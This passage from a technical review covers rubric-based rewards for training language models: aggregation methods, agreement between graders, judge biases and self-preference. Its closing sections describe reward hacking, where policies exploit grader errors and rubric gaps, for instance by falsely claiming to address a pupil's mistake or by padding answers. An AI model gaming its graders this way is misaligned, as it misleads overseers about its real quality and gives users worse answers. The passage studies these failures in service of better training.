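where the sum leaves out unanimous criteria. Each remaining criterion now has influence in proportion to its stated weight. The drawback is that rare verdicts have a very large effect. If 15 of 16 responses meet a criterion, the one that fails it lands 3.87 standard deviations below the mean on that criterion. If that failure is a grading mistake, training will strongly discourage a good response.

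*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) groups criteria by the capability they test, gives extra help to weak capabilities, and tries to preserve what the policy has learned about each one. Its abstract reports that the method as a whole gains up to 7.4 points over the untrained policy on science questions.

### Combining criteria that depend on each other

Changing the weights can't fix dependencies between criteria, because the result is still a sum in which each verdict counts separately. Lv and colleagues' method, GEAR, changes the verdicts before adding them up. For each prompt, it uses a graph of which criteria depend on which others, built in advance from the prompt and rubric. It then replaces the verdict $v_i$ on each criterion with

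$$q_i=v_i\prod_{j}\big(q_j+(1-q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where the product runs over the criteria that $i$ depends on. The number $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives if criterion $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for activation. If every $\lambda_{ji}$ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary weighted sum, and if they are all 0, it gives hard gating.

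Suppose correct mathematics is a strong prerequisite for two tutoring criteria, addressing the pupil's mistake and asking a question. Reply 3 then earns 0.6 points instead of 3 for addressing the mistake and 0.4 instead of 2 for asking a question, so its total falls from 10 points to 6. A reply whose mathematics was wrongly marked as incorrect would lose fewer points than under a gate, because it would keep the rest of its credit.

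GEAR beat the weighted sum on all three benchmarks, which test medical conversations, writing and legal tasks. The average score rose from 66.4 to 72.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 66.6 to 73.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, over three runs each. Lv and colleagues also report 96.5% less unearned credit than with the weighted sum, but GEAR is designed to remove that credit, so the benchmark scores are better evidence. A developer still has to get the graph right, because a missing dependency leaves unearned credit in place and a false one takes credit away from good responses.

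*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) combines vetoes, which act as gates, with saturation, which gives less credit for each further success of the same kind. A tutor who praises a pupil three times in one reply isn't three times as encouraging, but a weighted sum with a separate criterion for each instance of praise would credit all three in full. The policy could then collect easy points by repeating praise.

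Bessi (2025), in a newsletter article on the paper, reports that the method used more than 10,000 rubrics and about 5,000 training samples. It raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on humanities-focused benchmarks by 5.2 points, to 2.4 points above the much larger DeepSeek-V3. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the vetoes or the saturation contributed.

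A developer can also let the judge combine the criteria by showing it the rubric and asking for one overall score. This method worked best in Gunjal and colleagues' main experiment. They call it "implicit aggregation" and the weighted sum "explicit aggregation". For the explicit version, they converted the importance labels into weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for pitfalls, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. Avoiding one pitfall therefore counted as much as meeting three optional criteria, a ratio the paper doesn't justify.

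Implicit aggregation may have worked better because a judge who sees the whole reply can notice that its question builds on a false rule. However, the weight the judge gives each criterion is hidden and may change from one response to the next. Implicit aggregation also takes only one call to the judge, while separate verdicts may take ten. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) gives this as a reason for using the implicit method.

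### Weights from item response theory

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* replaces the sum with a statistical estimate. It assumes that every response has a single underlying quality $z$. The probability that a response of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ is

$$P_j(z)=\Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which half the responses meet the criterion. The discrimination $a_j$ measures how sharply the criterion separates better responses from worse ones. A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and criterion, and training updates it as the policy changes. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, with a prior that favours values near zero. The stated weights play no part in it.

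The paper proves that under this model, a weighted sum is the most informative signal about quality only if each weight is proportional to

$$\frac{a_j\,\phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)}{P_j(z)\,\big(1-P_j(z)\big)}$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. Since this depends on $z$, no fixed set of weights is best at every level of quality, unless all the criteria have the same difficulty and discrimination.

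科技行者's *用IRT测验理论给AI打分* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, describes an example with five equally weighted criteria. Two responses each meet four, so both have a weighted sum of 0.80. The one that fails the hardest criterion gets an estimated quality of +1.00, and the one that fails the easiest gets +1.61. However, a very good response can lose more by failing an easy criterion than a hard one, because when discrimination is equal, the expression above is largest for criteria far from the response's own level.

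With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the method earned 75.5% of the available rubric points on average over four datasets. Ordinary GRPO earned 73.8%, POW3R 74.7%, and DIVA, another method that weights criteria by how much their scores vary, 73.1%. Each figure comes from a single training run. With two other models, the new method's share of criteria met differed from ordinary GRPO's by only −0.2 and +0.1 points.

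The difficulty and discrimination estimates also show which criteria would be most informative to judge next. When the judge checked only half the criteria, selected using these estimates, the average score stayed within 0.1 points of the score from ordinary GRPO with all the criteria. On the two datasets where the researchers timed the updates, each update took 24% to 29% less time.

Assuming a single quality suits some rubrics better than others. In the paper's data, the estimated quality explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts. But the researchers acknowledge that rubrics with explicit trade-offs might need several qualities. Tutoring is a likely case, since the reply that is easiest to follow may also give away the answer.

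The table shows the advantages that six rules would give the four tutoring replies.

| Rule | Reply 1: gives the answer | Reply 2: asks about half-bars | Reply 3: teaches a false rule | Reply 4: correct but too technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | −1.63 | +0.82 | 0 | +0.82 |
| Gate on correct mathematics | −0.30 | +0.90 | −1.51 | +0.90 |
| GEAR | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Weights multiplied by $1+2p_j(1-p_j)$ | −1.66 | +0.77 | +0.09 | +0.80 |
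| Separate standardisation | −1.58 | +0.89 | −0.14 | +0.83 |
| Item response theory | −1.49 | +0.97 | +0.85 | −0.34 |

(The last row assumes equal discrimination, a prior variance of 1, and difficulties set from the group's pass rates by a formula that the paper uses in a simpler version of its method.)

Only the gate and GEAR strongly discourage the false rule, because someone specified that the other merits depend on correct mathematics. The fourth weighting rule slightly reinforces it, because three of the four replies are already correct and the weight shifts to criteria that half the replies meet. Item response theory reinforces it strongly, because reply 3 meets four of the five criteria and the estimate doesn't use the stated weights. One invented group of replies can't show which weighting rule would train a better tutor. But people have to supply the judgement that correct mathematics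 matters more than suitable language, because it can't be inferred from pass rates alone.

### Who should set the weights

People will disagree about the weights. A teacher might put most of the weight on withholding the answer, while a pupil with homework due in an hour might give that criterion none. The developer may worry more about complaints from parents. Their knowledge also differs, since the teacher has seen which misunderstandings last and the pupil knows whether the reply made sense.

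Averaging different people's weights gives more influence to someone who writes weights in the hundreds than to someone who uses single digits. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same total fixes this, but it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake.

The textbook chapter *Aggregation* introduces social choice theory as a mathematical foundation for combining people's preferences. The theory offers methods that use only rankings. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia apply it to people who have different reward functions. They measure how highly a person ranks a policy by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less. This makes rankings comparable without comparing the sizes of rewards, and allows voting methods such as approval voting and the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. Nobody can survey all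 the possible policies of a language model, so people would probably have to vote on a few trained models or a few sets of weights.

One set of weights may also not suit every situation. *ARCANE* (2025) warns that training on fixed preferences can generalise badly when the goals of the people involved change. A school could use the teacher's weights during lessons and weights closer to the pupil's for checking finished homework, as long as the policy's input states which setting applies.

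Expert judgements can provide evidence about which weights are better. The useful comparisons are pairs of replies in which each meets a criterion that the other fails, because any positive weights agree on the rest. If experts choose the better reply in many such pairs, a statistical model can estimate the weights that best predict their choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_j w_j(v_{Aj}-v_{Bj})}}$$

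Researchers can test the estimated weights by checking how well they predict experts' choices in new pairs. Adding a term for a combination of criteria, such as correct mathematics together with a question, would show whether a plain sum is good enough. These tests measure only what experts prefer. To find out what helps pupils, researchers would have to train tutors on different weights and compare how well each tutor's pupils later do without help.

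Most of the experiments on weighting don't address this question. Tyagi and colleagues' main image scores and those in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* measure how much of a rubric the policy satisfies, which presupposes that the rubric is correct. Tyagi and colleagues also ran six external image benchmarks. On these, with the smaller Qwen model, POW3R scored between 0.1 points lower and 1.2 points higher than the weighted sum.

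In a test by Gunjal and colleagues, the policy scored 38.8% on HealthBench questions when the rubrics had no importance labels and 37.2% when they did. The difference is small enough to be noise, and the judge may have inferred the importance of each criterion from its text. Weights matter less when good responses meet most of the criteria and bad ones meet few, because many different weights then produce nearly the same ranking. They matter more when criteria conflict, as when a tutor must choose between helping a pupil finish a problem and leaving the pupil something to work out.

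## Keeping scores consistent across graders

Every rule for combining criteria depends on a grader's verdicts, and graders can disagree. Reply 3 to the pupil stuck on 3/4 ÷ 1/2 taught a false rule and ended with "What do you get?" It earned 2 points for asking a question the pupil can act on, but a stricter grader might decide that a request to calculate doesn't count. Under the weighted sum, the reply's reward would then fall from 0.67 to 0.53 and its advantage from 0 to −0.58, so training would discourage a reply that it would otherwise have neither encouraged nor discouraged.

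Consistency involves four separate questions:

- Does a grader give the same verdict when it sees the same response and criterion again?
- Do different graders reach the same verdict?
- Does the verdict survive a rewording that leaves the criterion's meaning unchanged?
- Are the responses with higher scores actually better?

A grader that marked every criterion "met" would give the same scores across repeated runs, copies of the grader and changes in wording, but those scores would be useless for telling good responses from bad ones.

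### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of verdicts on which two graders match. It can look high just because most verdicts go the same way. Suppose two graders each judge the same 100 items:

| | Grader B: met | Grader B: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A: met | 80 | 5 |
| Grader A: not met | 5 | 10 |

They agree on 90 items. But each marks 85% of the items as met, so they would often agree even if they handed out those verdicts at random. The chance of a match would be 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the graders fill:

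$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.90-0.745}{1-0.745}\approx 0.61$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The weak spot is the failures. Of the 15 items that grader A fails, grader B fails only 10. If each grader had marked half the items as met, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. If each had marked 95% as met and they had never failed the same item, agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be slightly below zero.

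When one grader serves as the reference, researchers often report macro-F1 instead. The F1 score for "not met" combines the share of the grader's "not met" verdicts that match the reference with the share of the reference's "not met" verdicts that the grader also gives. Macro-F1 averages this score with the same score for "met", so both verdicts count equally even when "not met" is rare. In the example, the two scores are 0.67 and 0.94, and macro-F1 is 0.80. If both graders mark the same share of items as met, kappa equals twice the macro-F1 minus one.

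### How well people agree

The 53 readers in Diederich and colleagues' study had a median correlation of 0.31, but they were using their own standards. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite a 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby among the evidence that graders with a shared rubric can agree closely. They attribute this to the rubric narrowing what graders pay attention to.

That explanation is also somewhat worrying. The same paper cites Sadler's 2009 argument that preset criteria can miss qualities that experienced assessors recognise but find hard to list in advance. Two teachers might agree about a tutor's reply because both have stopped considering whether it would discourage the pupil.

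Graders may agree only modestly even when they are experts using a detailed rubric. Yang and colleagues had practising lawyers score legal documents with rubrics that other legal experts had written and reviewed. They reported moderate reliability (0.442) for documents scored by more than one lawyer.

Agreement between human graders affects how to interpret a model judge's results. If two experts have a kappa of 0.6 with each other, a model judge that reaches 0.9 with one of them has probably learned both the standard and that expert's habits.

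### How well models agree

LLM judges vary widely in quality even when they share the same instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with the majority vote of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The judges and the panel all graded a 7-billion-parameter model's responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts.

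| Judge | Agreement: medical | Agreement: science | Wrongly "met": medical | Wrongly "met": science | Wrongly "not met": medical | Wrongly "not met": science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
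| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

"Wrongly" here means against the panel's majority. The paper calls the error columns false-positive and false-negative rates, but each judge's three figures for a subject add up to about 100%, so they must be shares of all verdicts. This makes the 37.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B worse than it looks. In a separate analysis in the paper, the untrained policy met about 30% of the criteria by weight. If the share was similar here, Qwen3-30B-A3B credited more than half of the criteria that the responses had failed. A grader that marked every criterion "not met" would then have agreed with the panel on about 70% of medical verdicts, more than Qwen3-30B-A3B did. On the same assumption, kappa is about 0.83 for GPT-5 and 0.33 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

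GPT-4o-mini, the judge in Gunjal and colleagues' main experiment, disagreed with the panel on almost a quarter of the science verdicts.

The panel stands in for human experts, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested its members against about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field. The members scored a macro-F1 of 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100, which would correspond to a kappa of about 0.6 if models and experts marked similar shares of criteria as met. The researchers report that these scores are in the range of agreement between human graders on HealthBench and on PRBench, a benchmark with expert rubrics for professional reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B did as well as the panel members, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5.

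Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts. These figures can't be compared directly with those from the human comparison, which used a different measure and responses from older models. Close agreement among the models is weak evidence that experts would agree with them, since all three can make the same mistake.

### Biases in the verdicts

A judge can favour its own output even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models grade their own and each other's work on criteria that a program could check. They measured how often each judge marked a failed criterion as met, then divided the rate for its own output by the rate for output from other model families. On programming tasks, where each criterion was a unit test, the ratio was 1.8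 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5.

GPT-5's ratio is so large partly because its denominator is small, since GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly. The preference remained when the researchers compared outputs of similar difficulty, except among the easiest. On simpler criteria, such as avoiding commas, only two of the twelve judges clearly favoured themselves.

HealthBench has no programs to check whether an answer meets a criterion, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models as the reference. Relative to how it scored other models, Gemma 3 4B overrated its own answers by almost 11 points out of 100, and GPT-5 overrated its own by between 4 and 5. Two Llama judges, however, were less likely to overlook failures in their own answers than in other models' answers. Self-preference was stronger for criteria with negative weights and for topics such as communication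 and emergency referrals than for accuracy.

Self-preference probably distorts comparisons between models more than it distorts GRPO. All the responses in a group come from one policy, so a fixed bonus for that policy cancels out. If the judge also gives extra credit to the responses that most resemble its own writing, training would reinforce those.

The order of the criteria can also affect scores. Chen and colleagues list order and score labels among several biases that come from the layout of the grading prompt, and argue that switching to another judge won't remove them. Mahmoud and colleagues found that grading each medical criterion in a separate call, which removes any order, changed agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points. This suggests that the average effect of order may be small. Shuffling the criteria is still sensible, because verdicts that flip in opposite directions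 can cancel out in an average.

Wording can have a much larger effect, particularly on safety verdicts. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve versions of a grading prompt with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses it judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Even among versions with the same structure but different phrasing, the range was up to 20.1 percentage points. The mean kappa between versions was 0.62, about the same as between the two invented graders.

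Most of that variation came from requests involving copyright, where the share judged harmful varied by 39.6 points across prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. The judge seems to have been fairly consistent about chemical weapons and cybercrime, but not about how closely a paraphrase may follow a copyrighted text. Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with, so the experiment doesn't show which prompt is best.

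A judge should respond to changes in the standard but not to changes in its wording. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested judges for both, using records of AI agents' actions. Three annotators confirmed that certain rewrites of a safety policy kept its meaning. The researchers also reran the unchanged prompt three times per record to measure how often a judge contradicted itself when nothing had changed.

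Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the background rate. Moving the exceptions to the front was the most disruptive change for three of the four main judges. Between 18% and 43% of all flips occurred on clear cases after a rewrite that should not have affected the verdict. When the researchers switched from a strict policy to a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts flipped, almost all in the expected direction, so the judges were responding to the policy. Equivalent rewrites caused no extra flips in a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although 31% of the flips it did make were unjustified.

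Each criterion in a refusal rubric has to include its threshold. "Gives any operational detail" is a stricter standard than "gives detail that would clearly make a theft easier", and a judge will probably treat them differently.

### Random and one-sided errors

Training can tolerate a surprising amount of error if it is random. Let $f$ be the probability that a judge credits a criterion the response has failed, and $m$ the probability that it fails one the response has met. A response that meets the criterion then earns $1-m$ of its weight on average, and one that doesn't earns $f$. The difference is

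$$(1-m)-f = 1-f-m$$

If the judge makes each mistake 20% of the time, the better response still scores 0.6 higher on average. A single verdict may be wrong, but the random error in an average over 100 responses has a standard deviation of only 0.04.

Suppose two judges grade a criterion from the rubric on seasons, "States that steeper sunlight concentrates on less ground", and 20% of responses are vague, mentioning the angle of the sunlight without making this point. One judge errs at random on 20% of all responses. The other wrongly credits every vague response but makes no other errors, so both are right 80% of the time. With the first judge, a response that makes the point still earns more on average than a vague one, but with the second they earn the same. If vague responses are easier to write, the policy then has no incentive to learn the explanation, and grading more responses doesn't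 correct the error.

Grading errors are therefore dangerous when they depend on something the policy can change. If a judge errs when a response sounds confident or stays on topic, the policy can learn to exploit those errors, as Mahmoud and colleagues found. A judge that credits every failed criterion with the same probability weakens the training signal, but the signal still favors responses that meet the criteria.

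Random errors don't average out completely. GRPO magnifies small differences in reward even when they are only noise. The resulting updates have no consistent direction, but they waste training and can make it unstable. Random error also changes how much each criterion in a rubric counts. If $1-f-m$ is 0.9 for correct mathematics and 0.45 for suitable language, the language criterion has half the influence, relative to mathematics, that the weights imply.

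### What makes graders more consistent

Research on legal grading supports using yes-or-no items. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a review of that research, reports that finer scales lower agreement. It also reports lower agreement when language models expanded rubrics that people had written, so more detailed instructions are not necessarily clearer.

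Worked examples in a grading prompt can prevent specific misunderstandings. Mahmoud and colleagues include one for negative criteria, which judges can easily get backwards. If the criterion is that a response fails to give accurate information and the response is accurate, the right verdict is "not met". They didn't test how much the examples helped. In a tutoring rubric, the most useful examples would be borderline cases, such as whether "What do you get?" counts as a question the pupil can act on.

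A developer can also have the judge quote the passage that meets a criterion before it gives a verdict. A program can then confirm that the quotation is in the response. The quotation may still not support the verdict, but a person can check that in seconds. The method works less well for a criterion such as "the response makes no false claims", because no passage can show that it is met. The judge can only quote an error if it finds one.

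Letting the judge reason first may help more than giving it further guidance. Jayarao and colleagues (2026), cited by Chen and colleagues, found that models that reason before answering were about 10 points more accurate as judges than models that don't. Adding rubric guidance gave only a marginal improvement and took more than eight times as much compute. But Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning didn't reduce self-preference bias on simple instructions.

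Splitting a judgement into smaller ones has mixed results. It helps when a criterion asks for two things and a judge gives credit for one. But Zhang cites earlier work on question answering in which one overall judgement against a rubric matched or beat checking an answer claim by claim on several benchmarks. Splitting is likely to miss omissions, because the judge checks only the claims that are in the response. The shorter of the two answers about the seasons, for instance, would pass every such check. A rubric that lists the missing step would catch the omission, but only if its writer thought to include that step. A reasonable safeguard is a separate criterion, judged on the whole response, for whether the explanation is coherent.

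Calibration uses a judge's known error rates to correct its verdicts. If $v$ is 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", the corrected value is

$$\frac{v-f}{1-f-m}$$

which averages 1 for responses that meet the criterion and 0 for those that don't. Under GRPO, subtracting $f$ from every response has no effect, so the correction amounts to dividing the criterion's weight by $1-f-m$. This restores the balance between criteria that the judge grades well and badly. It does nothing about errors that depend on the style of the response, because it assumes a single error rate for all of them.

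Panels reduce errors that their members don't share. If three judges each err 20% of the time and independently, their majority errs about 10% of the time. If they all misread the same responses, it still errs 20% of the time. Real panels are somewhere in between. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five families was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though some remained. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families. In the comparison with experts by Mahmoud and colleagues, a three-judge panel failed a criterion only if all its members did. Its combined verdict scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, slightly below the best single member in each field.

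Disagreement within a panel is useful even if the majority vote isn't used as a reward. Pombal and colleagues found less self-preference after removing criteria that judges often disagreed on. For teaching, though, rewriting such criteria is probably better than removing them, because the most important ones, such as whether a hint came too soon, may be among the hardest to agree on.

Of these remedies, only human audits can find errors that all the models share. An audit should sample "met" and "not met" verdicts separately, because a random sample may contain few of the rarer kind. Estimating an error rate of around 10% to within 3 points takes nearly 400 verdicts of each kind. Two people need to grade some of the items so that the developer can tell a judge's mistakes from ordinary disagreement between human graders. The developer also has to repeat the audit during training, because the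 policy's responses change and a judge that graded the early ones accurately may misgrade later ones.

### When consistent scores miss quality

Graders can agree on every verdict and still measure the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues describe a study that compared rubric scores for business conversations with how often those conversations led to a sale or similar result. Some rubric dimensions correlated strongly with this outcome, and others hardly at all. Better agreement among graders on the uncorrelated dimensions would not have made those scores better predictors of the outcome.

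*JudgmentBench* makes a stronger case against rubrics. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three levels of quality for each of 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, such as drafting a checklist for a stock purchase. On some tasks a lawyer scored the documents with an expert-written rubric, and on others the lawyer compared them in pairs. The 51 lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

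For each task, the researchers ranked the three levels by average rubric score, and separately by a statistical model of the comparisons. The correlation with the intended ranking averaged 0.150 for rubric scores and 0.908 for comparisons. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes each, compared with 4.7 for a rubric score.

The gap is much smaller for individual judgements. Lawyers preferred the document of higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons, while rubric scores ranked it higher 54.2% of the time. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If each comparison is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. So 0.908 measures the combined judgement of many lawyers. Pooling helps rubric scores less, because averaging more of them only brings the result closer to the ranking that the rubric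 itself produces, and if the rubric omits something important, every grader who follows it will omit it too.

The researchers created the quality levels by instructing the model to be excellent, good or intermediate on six dimensions, including analytical depth, completeness and nuance. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience found the differences realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent document to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs. But nobody independently established that a given "excellent" document was better legal work than its "good" counterpart.

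The instruction also made excellent documents longer, typically twice the length of intermediate ones, and choosing the longer document would have matched the intended ranking in 99.3% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore regenerated the lower-quality document to be longer than the excellent one. In 300 repeated comparisons, the lawyers' preference for the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, lawyers would prefer the excellent document only 57% of the time with length balanced, and length would account for about two thirds of its original advantage over an even split.

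That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, but the researchers didn't repeat the rubric scoring with reversed lengths, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Length can also reflect quality. A longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and the regenerated documents may have gained useful content along with the extra words.

The rubric scores are also ambiguous. About three quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties, which could mean that the rubrics were too coarse or that the documents really contained the same required points. When GPT-5.4 scored the documents, the excellent ones earned more points for merits but also lost more for errors and irrelevant material. Ignoring those deductions raised the share of tasks on which excellent documents outscored intermediate ones from 37% to 83%. If the longer documents contained more errors, the deductions were right and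 the intended ranking was wrong. With human graders, ignoring the deductions made little difference.

The result is still a serious warning, because scores from expert-written rubrics barely reflected differences that experts could see when they compared documents side by side. But comparisons have drawbacks too, so the result doesn't mean developers should replace rubrics with them. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was considerably stronger when judges compared pairs, and a preference alone doesn't show which part of a response to fix. Developers can also combine the two methods. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* describes a test on US law exams in which a judge that compared answers, given the rubric, did as well as ordinary rubric grading.

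## How trained models exploit rubrics

Developers usually test a grader on responses that were not written to earn a high score, but training also reinforces responses that score well only because of a flaw in the grading. The reward can then keep rising while quality stalls or falls, a problem called reward hacking.

A model can exploit a grader's mistake or a gap in the rubric. The rubric for the pupil stuck on 3/4 ÷ 1/2 had the criterion "The reply addresses the pupil's own mistake". Suppose the policy learns to begin with "I can see where you went wrong, so let's fix it" but never identifies the mistake. If the grader marks the criterion as met, it gives false credit. Suppose instead that a reply meets all five criteria and then adds six paragraphs about other ways to divide fractions. Every verdict is correct, but the pupil has to find one useful question in a page of text. A better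 grader would correct the first reply's score but not the second's, because the rubric has no criterion against the extra text.

Mahmoud and colleagues studied both failures. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and science prompts, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Their panel of three stronger models graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect the reward.

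### When the grader gives false credit

Every 25 updates, the researchers generated new responses to 300 test prompts in each field. They looked for criteria that the training grader now marked as met but had marked as not met at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

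If the newly credited criteria are worth 40 points and the panel unanimously rejects 16 points' worth, the rate is 40%.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

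Part of the rise may come from slower real progress, because the rate is the share of newly gained credit that is false. Suppose a policy gains 60 points of real credit and 40 of false credit between two checks, a rate of 40%. If it later gains only 20 points of real credit and another 40 of false credit between checks, the rate rises to 67%.

HealthBench provides a separate check, in which GPT-4.1 grades responses against physicians' criteria. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by update 200, then fell to 0.277 by update 450. The paper reports that it lost 25% of its gain, but the loss calculated from these scores is about 20%. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316 by update 450.

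Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of false credit into three kinds of mistake. The examples here use criteria for explaining the seasons:

- **Accepting part of a criterion (36.0%).** The criterion requires both a steeper angle of sunlight and longer days, but the response gives only one.
- **Treating something implied as stated (34.6%).** The response says the summer Sun is high in the sky, and the grader assumes it has explained why this warms the ground.
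- **Matching too loosely (29.4%).** The response discusses the Earth's rotation, and the grader accepts this as a statement about the tilt of its axis.

GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, but the different types occurred in nearly the same proportions. The grading instructions already said that a criterion with several parts is met only if every part is met, so splitting such criteria, as *Chasing the Tail* recommends, would probably work better than repeating the instruction. The percentages are approximate because one language model described each mistake and another sorted the descriptions.

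### When the rubric omits what matters

For the second failure, the researchers compared the untrained model with the final medical policy trained using GPT-OSS-120B. The three panel models judged both models' answers to 500 prompts, once with the rubrics and once without. They chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubrics, but chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't.

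Leaving out ties, the paper's counts give 86% and 82%. On 70% of these prompts, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it. The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
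| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The prompt for the judges without a rubric listed the first five qualities in the table and instructed them to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. It also based the score for factual correctness on the number of false claims, so an answer twice as long with the same proportion of errors would score lower. These standards are reasonable for medical advice, but they are stricter about padding than a user might be. The size of the decline depends partly on these standards.

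The decline was much smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues say the weaker pattern is consistent with HealthBench's more balanced criteria. Those criteria can't explain the smaller fall in ratings, because the policy never trained on them and these judges didn't see them. The prompts must account for at least some of the difference.

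### Why merits are easier to list than faults

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics rewarded adding material too heavily. A language model classified 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical prompts. Presence criteria, which a response meets by containing something, accounted for 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which it meets by avoiding something or being free of error, accounted for 8.6%. The remaining 1.1% fit neither group.

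A good answer about the seasons needs only a few facts, which a rubric writer can copy from a reference answer. The writer has to predict the many possible faults, because a reference answer doesn't contain them. An answer might blame the Earth's distance from the Sun, confuse the tilt with the daily rotation, or bury a correct explanation under irrelevant detail. Faults are also harder to grade, because a grader has to check every claim to confirm that none is false.

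The usual instructions for writing rubrics can add to the imbalance. Gunjal and colleagues told their rubric-writing model to include conciseness only if brevity was valued, and then only as an optional criterion, which carries the lowest weight.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from RubricHub, the collection that also supplied the rubrics for Mahmoud and colleagues' study. The question is at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One sentence could answer it, but the rubric has 16 criteria. Among other things, they require a separate section on the upper age limit, a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Two other criteria reward a brief, focused answer. A policy can lose the points for both and still raise its total score by adding the material the other criteria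 require.

Even a criterion against errors may not stop a model from adding sentences to gain points. Suppose an extra sentence has a 10% chance of meeting a 5-point criterion and a 10% chance of containing a false claim, and another criterion awards 4 points only if the response has no errors. The sentence gains 0.5 points on average and loses at most 0.4, so adding it raises the expected score. After the first error, the 4 points are already lost, and further errors don't lower the score.

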